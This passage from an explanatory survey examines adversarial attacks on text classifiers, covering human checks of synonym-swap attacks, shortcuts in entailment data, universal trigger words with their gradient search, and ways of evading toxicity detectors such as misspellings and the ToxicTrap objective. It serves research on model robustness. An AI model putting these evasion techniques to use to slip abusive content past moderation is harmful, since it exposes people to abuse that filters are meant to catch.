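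Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until readers agreed that the meaning survived. The version they tested accepted a replacement word with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7). After a survey about pairs of words, they raised this minimum to 0.9. They then generated texts at five different sentence-similarity thresholds, collected ratings for each, and settled on 0.98. They also added the grammar checker. These are the results against BERT:

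| Data set | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every data set. The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, success on MR rose to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. There are no ratings for SNLI and MultiNLI, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 0.98 suits an eight-word hypothesis.

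The earlier comparison of search methods traced TextFooler's apparent lead over GeneticAttack to looser constraints. The ratings also show that this comparison was fair in terms of quality, since workers rated the output of the two searches about the same under the strict filters (4.06 and 4.11).

The share of MR reviews with a valid adversarial example may be higher than 10.6%, because a threshold high enough to raise the average rating to 4 also rejects good replacements that score below the threshold. Some bad replacements still pass, since 4 is only an average.

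### From single words to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They examined four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. Their workers rated each substitution separately, within an 11-word fragment, on a seven-point scale for how well it preserved the fragment's meaning.

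Workers gave an average rating of "somewhat agree" or better to only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity filter of the four, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that a substitution keeps the meaning. PWWS's figure rose to 21% when workers saw the two words without context, which suggests that WordNet often supplied a real synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

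Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid attacks as

share valid ≈ Σ p(i) × pⁱ,

where the sum runs over the number of changed words i, p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words, and p is the probability that a single substitution is valid.

With p = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time. Two changes leave 0.24² = 5.8%, three leave 0.24³ = 1.4% and four leave 0.3%. Suppose that 10% of successful attacks change one word, 20% change two, 30% change three and 40% change four. (These shares are invented.) The total is then

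0.10 × 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.058 + 0.30 × 0.014 + 0.40 × 0.003 ≈ 0.041,

or about 4%. From the real numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues concede is false. Valid substitutions may cluster in certain texts, for example because some reviews use words with many close synonyms. In the extreme case, where the substitutions in a text are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of three-word attacks would be valid rather than 1.4%.

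Hauser and colleagues expect the error to go the other way. They argue that readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate, and that the last substitution tends to be the mildest, because most of these attacks choose the most similar text once they are about to succeed. If the last substitution is better than average, the earlier ones must be worse, which makes a fully valid text less likely. However, in a one-word attack the last substitution is the only one, so the formula is too pessimistic for those attacks. They supply more than half of the 4% in the example above, so the estimate may not be too high overall. Still, even 24% would mean that most three-word attacks fail this test.

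The bigger problem is that the formula rejects a whole text when one substitution changes a word's meaning, even if the text's correct label stays the same. In one of the ten random attempts, TextFooler replaced "clever bits" with "clever smithereens" in a review that calls a film "only partly satisfying". The substitution is silly, but the review is no more favourable than before. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore good evidence that these attacks rarely preserve meaning as their designers claimed, but much weaker evidence that BERT's new labels were correct.

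Without relying on any of these assumptions, Hauser and colleagues also confirmed that TextFooler's sentence filter lets a text drift from the original, as the published pseudocode had suggested. When they made the filter compare every version with the original at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### Asking readers for the label

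Jin and colleagues included a small human check in their paper on TextFooler. Two native speakers labeled the original and altered versions of 100 film-review sentences that fooled an LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs that fooled BERT. The two versions received the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Discounting the attack's success rates accordingly leaves them at about 88% for the reviews and 81% for the pairs.

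A much larger study gives a less favourable result for attacks in general. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals. This gap of 17 percentage points is a better measure of the attacks' damage than the 28% error rate on altered texts, which the paper emphasises, because participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals.

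Participants chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE (another attack that gets its words from a masked language model), close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 85.9% for TextFooler, and TextFooler's was not significantly different from that for the original texts. Readers therefore couldn't reliably identify the sentiment of most BAE texts, but they could for most TextFooler texts.

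Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether the altered texts preserved the original's meaning. The average rating was only 2.11 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and 2.47 for TextFooler. Texts with more changed words got lower meaning ratings, but participants labelled them correctly just as often. Hauser and colleagues' formula, in which each additional changed word makes a text less likely to be valid, therefore matches the direction of the meaning ratings but not the labelling results. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, none longer than 50 words, so the averages may not hold for a typical attack on a long review.

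Long reviews seem to keep their labels better. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared four automated attacks on a classifier with attacks by 43 crowd workers, using 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace individual words and see how the classifier's confidence changed, and they were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. They changed the classifier's prediction 48.8% of the time. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

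Of the texts that fooled the classifier, 93% of TextFooler's kept their sentiment, compared with 86% of those from a genetic attack, 82% of BAE's and only 58% of those written by people. People needed far fewer queries per success than TextFooler, 11 compared with 515. All of these percentages are somewhat too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

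The same data show that searching for edits that fool the classifier favors edits that change the sentiment. When the workers' edits failed to fool the classifier, 90% of the texts kept their sentiment, compared with 58% when they succeeded. For BAE, the figures were 97% and 82%.

One review in the study called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and the classifier switched to positive. Raters who read the whole altered review gave it 1.0 for sentiment, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest was still scathing. Judges who saw only a short fragment would surely have rejected the substitution. The altered review still meets the formal definition of an adversarial example, since its correct label is still negative.

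### How the question changes the answer

The results for TextFooler can be set side by side:

| Study | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of a full review | 93% keep their label |
| Jin and colleagues | Label of a single review sentence | 92% keep their label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Label of a text of up to 50 words | 85.9% labelled correctly |
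| Jin and colleagues | Whether two sentences are similar | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one substitution preserves a fragment's meaning | 24% "somewhat agree" or better |

The studies used different texts and target models, so small differences between their results mean little. But the three that asked for a label agree fairly well, and so do the three that asked about preserved meaning. The question about similarity also concerns meaning, but it gave a high score. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one word reverses the sense, according to Morris and colleagues, who warn against using the ready-made questionnaire with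 this wording on Amazon's crowdsourcing site.

Asking people whether an altered text keeps its meaning can produce misleading answers. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good" without changing the meaning, apparently because they judged whether both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning and test pairs with known answers, such as "sofa" and "couch". Highlighting the changed word probably lowers ratings, because it draws attention to the difference.

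A claim that a sentiment classifier makes mistakes should rest on whether the altered texts keep their true label, which is the test that matches the definition. Preserving meaning matters to an attacker who needs to deliver a particular message, and to researchers who claim that their attack changes nothing important.

### Filtering by vote

Researchers can also use human judgements to build a test set. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by generating altered texts for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and keeping only those that passed several filters.

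Two automatic filters removed any text that failed to fool all three models used to generate the attacks, and any word-level attack that changed more than 15% of the words. Crowd workers then checked the remaining texts. To qualify, each worker had to label 20 practice examples, with feedback, and get at least 85% right. Five workers labelled each altered text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

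The filters cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0% on sentiment analysis and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MultiNLI. No filtered attack had a success rate above 11%. TextBugger, which introduces typos, still succeeded 8.9% of the time on MultiNLI, far more often than TextFooler, probably because readers can usually still recognise a misspelt word, while a poor synonym may change what the sentence implies.

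Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their conclusion that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts, and a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, can still be valid. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% lacked sufficient agreement and another 20% to 30% had changed their label, so the annotators accepted between 30% and 50%.

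AdvGLUE shows that valid adversarial examples exist and can fool models that weren't used to generate them. One such model, ELECTRA, averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE, compared with 93.2% on the original tests. But the benchmark consists largely of texts selected because they fool models, so these scores don't measure how often a valid attack succeeds on an ordinary text.

### Checks since 2025

Automatic scores can still mislead researchers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on the automatic measures in a shared task, a competition in which several teams tackle the same problem. Human evaluators judged that only 7% of the sampled texts preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The researchers attribute this to deleted words and to replacements from a masked language model,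 which included antonyms. Nearly all the sampled texts targeted a model hardened by adversarial training, which may have required more drastic edits than usual.

Some papers still have no human check. *destroR* (2025), which tests attacks on Bangla classifiers, measures meaning only by automatic similarity and acknowledges that this can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning.

Others use a language model as the judge. For *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack that needs only the classifier's label, the researchers had GPT-4o label texts from five attacks. Ten volunteers labelled a separate sample from the same attacks:

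| Data set | Correct label according to GPT-4o | Correct label according to volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| MR (short reviews) | 61% to 66% | 63% to 70% |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 61% to 92% | 64% to 91% |

The close match is encouraging, although it is between averages, not individual texts. The results also fit the pattern that long reviews keep their labels better than short ones. On short reviews, the new attack fooled BERT 90.7% of the time with the smallest query budget, but GPT-4o gave only 66.2% of the altered texts the correct label. The attack therefore produced valid successes on roughly 60% of the reviews.

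A model used as a judge is also a classifier, so an altered text may fool it too. Researchers would then count a valid adversarial example as invalid. A judge can also make the opposite error and miss a real change in meaning. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama accepted fragments of spam messages as faithful rewrites.

*S1-Evo* (2026) used three language models to check whether 400 texts from successful attacks kept their correct label, and 96.75% were judged to have done so. The attack adds misleading material without changing the original wording, so a high figure is plausible. But the audit included no human labels to check the models' judgments against.

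*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language-model judges on 529 edited restaurant reviews that people had already labelled for sentiment. The judges rejected half of the edits that were correct according to the human labels, partly because they also objected to awkward wording and other changes in meaning. The researchers also planted faulty edits that changed the strength of an opinion. A single judge accepted 58% to 68% of these, and requiring both judges to agree reduced this to 18% or less.

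Attacks may make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. Those judges decided whether a chatbot's output was harmful, which is a different task from deciding whether a review is still negative. But the paper attributes part of the problem to the unusual text that attacks produce, and a judge of altered reviews has to read unusual text too.

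## Why are textual entailment models easy to mislead?

The correct label in textual entailment depends on how two sentences relate, so changing a single word can change it, whereas most words in a film review can change without affecting the sentiment. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which the premise entails. If an attack changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", the premise no longer establishes whether the hypothesis is true, and the correct label becomes neutral. A classifier that switches to neutral is right, but the switch still counts as a successful attack.

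It also matters whether the replacement word is more general or more specific. Replacing "kid" in the hypothesis with "person" keeps the entailment, but replacing it with "girl" breaks it. In the premise, the effects are reversed. A similarity score can't capture this difference because it is the same whichever word replaces the other. TextFooler's sentence filter also has very little effect on such short texts. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on film-review sentences, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI.

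Invalid changes therefore explain part of TextFooler's success on entailment, but probably not most of it, because readers gave 85% of the altered SNLI pairs their original label. Much of the rest comes from shortcuts the classifiers learned from their training data.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, they had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. They found quick ways to do this. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vague, mentioning only "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is "not taking money" for them.

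Such writing habits leave annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the data that give away the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten data sets, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

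Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the words that give the label away, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The ratio inside the logarithm is 1 if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose, in an invented example, that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions and a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions. The word then occurs in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. A word that occurs only ten times, always in contradictions, would have a higher ratio, 3, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. This lowers the first ratio to about 2.3 and the second to about 1.1.

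Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "nothing" point strongly to contradiction. So does "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Words like "tall", "favorite" and "because" point to neutral, and "animal" and "outdoors" to entailment. The instructions for SNLI's workers may have encouraged some of these patterns, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field". Length is another clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

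A classifier that sees both sentences might still ignore these clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test sets into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. That seems right, but 72.7% is more than twice the accuracy of random guessing, so the model must also be using the premise. The hard pairs probably also include more than their share of debatable labels, which would lower any model's score.

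Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) addresses the same problem, again starting from a model that receives only the hypothesis.

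### One word that works on almost every pair

An attacker can turn these clues into an attack that needs no search at all when it is used. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of words that produces a chosen wrong label when someone adds it to any input. If t is the trigger, x an input, f the classifier and ỹ the wrong label, the aim is to find the t that minimises

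the average over all x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where L is a loss that falls as the classifier gives more probability to ỹ. The search has white-box access and builds on HotFlip:

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with a neutral word such as "the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, and compute the average gradient g of the loss with respect to the trigger word's embedding.
3. Use HotFlip's estimate, (e_new − e_old) · g, to find the words in the vocabulary that would reduce the loss most.
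4. Run the classifier with the most promising candidates (40 of them for SNLI), keep the best, and repeat with another batch.

Averaging over a batch makes the trigger universal, because a word that helps the attack on one text but hurts it on the others gets an unfavorable estimate.

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They built the triggers from two classifiers, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and kept a third aside to see whether the triggers would transfer. That one was a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo, a type of word embedding that takes account of context. These are the accuracies on pairs whose correct label is entailment:

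| Model | No word added | "nobody" | "never" | "sad" | "championship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 89.49% | 0.03% | 0.50% | 1.51% | 0.83% |
| Decomposable Attention | 89.46% | 0.15% | 1.07% | 0.50% | 0.06% |
| Decomposable Attention with ELMo | 90.88% | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.71% | 0.77% |

The paper's headline result is a drop in accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, which matches the average of the three models for the trigger "championship". The triggers worked just as well on the model that was not used to find them. The type of error depended on the trigger. With "nobody", Decomposable Attention labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions, and with "championship" it labelled 98.40% of them as neutral.

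Wallace and colleagues don't report checking how people would label the altered pairs, and some of the new labels are defensible. "Never a kid is running" is bad English, but a reader could reasonably take it as a denial, and "sad a kid is running" adds something the premise doesn't say. "Championship" is a better test because it hardly forms a claim.

The triggers are more convincing as evidence of what the classifiers had learned. When Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, "nobody" came first for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats" were in the top 0.01%. They also used words with high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Someone with a copy of the training data could therefore mislead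 the classifier without querying it.

The same method works on sentiment, where Wallace and colleagues excluded opinion words from the triggers. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make sentiment triggers more natural and got phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. But a human reader might also call a review negative if it opened with those words, so an attack that allows opinion words mostly tests whether the classifier can read them.

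### When the hypothesis repeats the premise

Triggers were much less effective against contradictions, lowering accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because it isn't written to repeat the words of any particular premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this habit directly with a data set called HANS. It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

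| Shortcut | What it assumes | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

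These shortcuts usually work on the training data. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right for 89% of these pairs. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, and a classifier could handle those with another shortcut, treating the negation as a sign of contradiction.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, 10,000 for each shortcut. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the correct label was entailment, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases when it was non-entailment. Among the non-entailment pairs, BERT scored 0% on those that swap subject and object,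 such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did best on those with clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", where it was right about half the time.

The sentences are odd, and people find some of them hard. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, but crowd workers averaged only 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the workers for failing simple control questions. The workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models' errors were nearly all on non-entailments, as expected if they relied on the shortcuts.

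An earlier test used simpler sentences. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word to make the hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". The correct label is contradiction, because SNLI's annotators assume that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word already occurred in the training data, and three crowd workers checked each pair. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would score 94.1% on the new test, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own. The models, all trained on SNLI, did much worse:

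| Model | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with word relations from WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

A simple rule that looks up how the two words are related in WordNet scored 85.8%, slightly less than the 87% a program would score by always answering "contradiction", since 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and advise against using the set as a main benchmark. But the imbalance makes the models' scores look worse, because they could have done well by labelling every changed sentence a contradiction.

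ESIM's accuracy depended on which words had changed. It was right on 96.1% of pairs that swapped colours but only 3.3% of those that swapped planets, which SNLI's captions rarely mention. Its accuracy was 40.2% when the two words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data, 70.6% when there were one to four such examples, and 98.5% when there were a hundred or more. ESIM scored 99.7% on synonyms, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet rule, but Glockner and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the overlap between the sentences rather than recognising the synonyms.

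Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust its word embeddings during training, made more errors when the contradicting words had similar embeddings. Its accuracy was 46.2% for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, and 20.2% for those above 0.9. Attacks that replace words with others that have similar embeddings therefore tend to produce the kinds of examples such a model handles worst.

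### People writing against the model

HANS and the single-word test each check for one kind of error that researchers had already suspected. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid crowd workers to find whatever errors they could. Each worker was given a premise, usually several sentences long, and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The worker then saw the model's predicted probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, at least two other people had to confirm the error.

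One premise was that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", a contradiction that the model labelled entailment. The words shared by the two texts could have caused the mistake. Even for this pair, one of the three people who checked it chose neutral.

The first round used BERT. For the second, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added the first round's examples to its training data. For the third, they also trained it on the second round's examples and took premises from news, fiction, speech and other sources. Workers caused confirmed model errors in 18.3% of attempts in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. On Wikipedia premises alone, the third-round rate was 6.9%. The drop after the first round reflects both the better model and the extra training.

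Over the three rounds, the model's prediction differed from the writer's label on 18.5% of the examples, but other people confirmed that the model was wrong on only 9.5%. About half of the hypotheses that seemed to fool the model were therefore unclear or wrongly labelled, even though people had written them with a specific label in mind. For automated attacks on entailment models that skip this check, the share of faulty examples is probably at least as high.

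The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so scores on them are low by design. These are the accuracies that Nie and colleagues reported in 2019, where chance is 33%:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
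| RoBERTa, trained on all the data, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

BERT scores zero in the first round because that round collected examples BERT had gotten wrong. The last two rows are more informative. RoBERTa gained less than three points from reading the premise in the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are very hard, which is plausible because 58% of the examples in their linguistic analysis required outside knowledge or additional facts.

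But the hypothesis-only model also scored well above chance once its training data included the new examples. It reached 43% to 50% on the three rounds, compared with 29% to 33% when it was trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the artefacts in those older datasets did not help it. The crowd workers had evidently introduced new artefacts, even while competing against a model.

Better pretraining helped with some of the older problems. RoBERTa scored 84.5% on SNLI's hard pairs without the new data and 84.7% with it, while the best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 72.7%. The new data helped more with numerical reasoning, raising RoBERTa's score on a separate stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%.

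### Lack of understanding or biased data?

McCoy and colleagues suggest that high scores on entailment tests may come from invalid shortcuts rather than a deeper understanding of language. A likely explanation is that the training data rewarded these shortcuts. If a shortcut is right 89% of the time and the exceptions are rare, training does little to steer a model toward a better method.

McCoy and colleagues' own experiments offer good support for this reply. They added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained the four models. All but Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and so can't tell who paid whom, then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. Other research had already shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Its initial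 0% on swapped subjects and objects is therefore more likely to come from the training data than from an inability to represent the difference.

However, a model can pass HANS after this training by memorising the templates. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some sentence types out of the added data. BERT did well on new sentences beginning with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But when they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis and kept those that don't, BERT got every one of the omitted type wrong. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

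The data can't be the whole explanation either, because models trained on the same data behaved differently. SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the subsequence and constituent cases. MultiNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the shortcuts, and the other two models did not use it.

Researchers can help separate the explanations by training a model on a few examples from a difficult test and seeing whether its accuracy recovers. Liu and colleagues did this in 2019, and according to Arockiaraj and colleagues, the result depended on the type of error. A few examples greatly improved accuracy on word overlap and negation, which suggests a gap in the training data. They made little difference to accuracy on spelling errors, which suggests a weakness in the model. Numerical reasoning improved, but accuracy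 on the original test fell.

Biased data is the better explanation for why the models learned the shortcuts in this section, but it doesn't rule out a lack of understanding. ESIM needed several examples of contradictory sentences for each pair of words before it was reliable, whereas a person who knows what Mars and Venus are needs no such examples for that pair. These results, from models published between 2016 and 2019, are clearer evidence of a narrow ability to generalise from examples than of a general inability to understand language.

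## How do toxicity detectors fail under deliberate alteration?

Most attacks on sentiment and entailment models succeed if they cause any wrong label. Someone who posts abuse wants a toxic comment to be scored as harmless. Scoring a harmless comment as toxic doesn't help them, though it can silence other people. A success rate that combines both errors can therefore mislead, as with fake news.

Attackers have more freedom with toxicity detectors than in sentiment analysis or textual entailment, because an altered insult has to keep its meaning but doesn't have to look natural. The correct label is also less certain than in those tasks, and an alteration that softens a comment can make people disagree about whether it is toxic.

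### Early attacks on Perspective and hate-speech models

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective shortly after Jigsaw launched it, using nine phrases from its demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They changed the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words by hand until the score dropped. The original phrases scored 79% to 91% toxic, and the altered ones 2% to 20%. A change that worked in one phrase also worked in others, so an attacker would not need a new search for every comment.

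Nine phrases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Hosseini and colleagues selected the alterations that worked. They found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so the low toxicity scores were due more to the search for effective alterations than to misspelling itself.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, attacked seven hate-speech models from earlier papers. They misspelled words, changed the boundaries between words, or added unrelated harmless words. Every model was vulnerable to some degree. Combining two of these attacks completely defeated the word-based models, severely weakened the character-based ones, and lowered Perspective's scores.

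Misspellings affect word-based models more than character-based ones because a word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word. If someone misspells an insult, the word-based model loses it, while a character-based model still receives most of the same letter sequences. One word-based model correctly classified about 89% of offensive tweets as not hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for four others. Gröndahl and colleagues traced this result to the model's small vocabulary. On average, it didn't know more than 40% of the words in each of these tweets, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

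Adding harmless words to a toxic comment leaves the abuse intact, so there is little doubt that the altered comment is still toxic. Synonym swaps are a less valid test because they may remove what made the comment abusive.

These results concern models from 2017 and 2018, but evasion is still possible. A 2026 study of thirteen widely deployed moderation systems found detection rates below 1% for altered content that people recognised more than 86% of the time.

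### Detectors with several labels

Some detectors do more than separate toxic from harmless text. A multiclass detector assigns one of several labels, such as benign, offensive or hateful. A multilabel detector can assign several at once, such as insult and threat. If an attack removes the threat label but leaves the insult label, the filter still catches the comment.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, designed an attack called ToxicTrap with this in mind. For a binary or multiclass detector F with a benign label b, the goal is

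F(x) ≠ b and F(x′) = b.

For a multilabel detector, let F_b be 1 if the detector assigns the benign label and 0 if it doesn't, and let F_t be the same for a toxic label t. The goal becomes

F_b(x) = 0, F_b(x′) = 1, and F_t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t.

ToxicTrap measures progress towards this goal by adding the benign score to the sum of (1 − score) over the toxic labels. Suppose a hypothetical detector scores a comment 0.10 for benign, 0.90 for insult and 0.60 for threat. The total is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60. If a word swap changes the scores to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.30, the total rises to 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.55, so the search keeps the swap. It then continues, because the benign score must be above 0.5 and both toxic scores below 0.5.

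The rest of the attack resembles TextFooler, except that ToxicTrap ranks words by replacing each one with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it, and it can misspell words as well as swap them. It starts only from toxic comments that the detector labels correctly. These are the results with the settings that Bespalov and colleagues recommend, against BERT on tweets and a smaller relative of BERT on Wikipedia comments:

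| Detector | Success rate | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, Wikipedia comments | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
| Multilabel, Wikipedia comments | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| Multiclass, tweets | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |

The lower rate on tweets is probably due more to the data than to the type of detector. About 82% of the test tweets are offensive or hateful, and the training tweets have a similar mix, so a detector trained on them would tend to label doubtful text as toxic. Only about 5% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, which would favor the non-toxic label. A beam search raised the rate on tweets to 90.1% but used about nine times as many queries.

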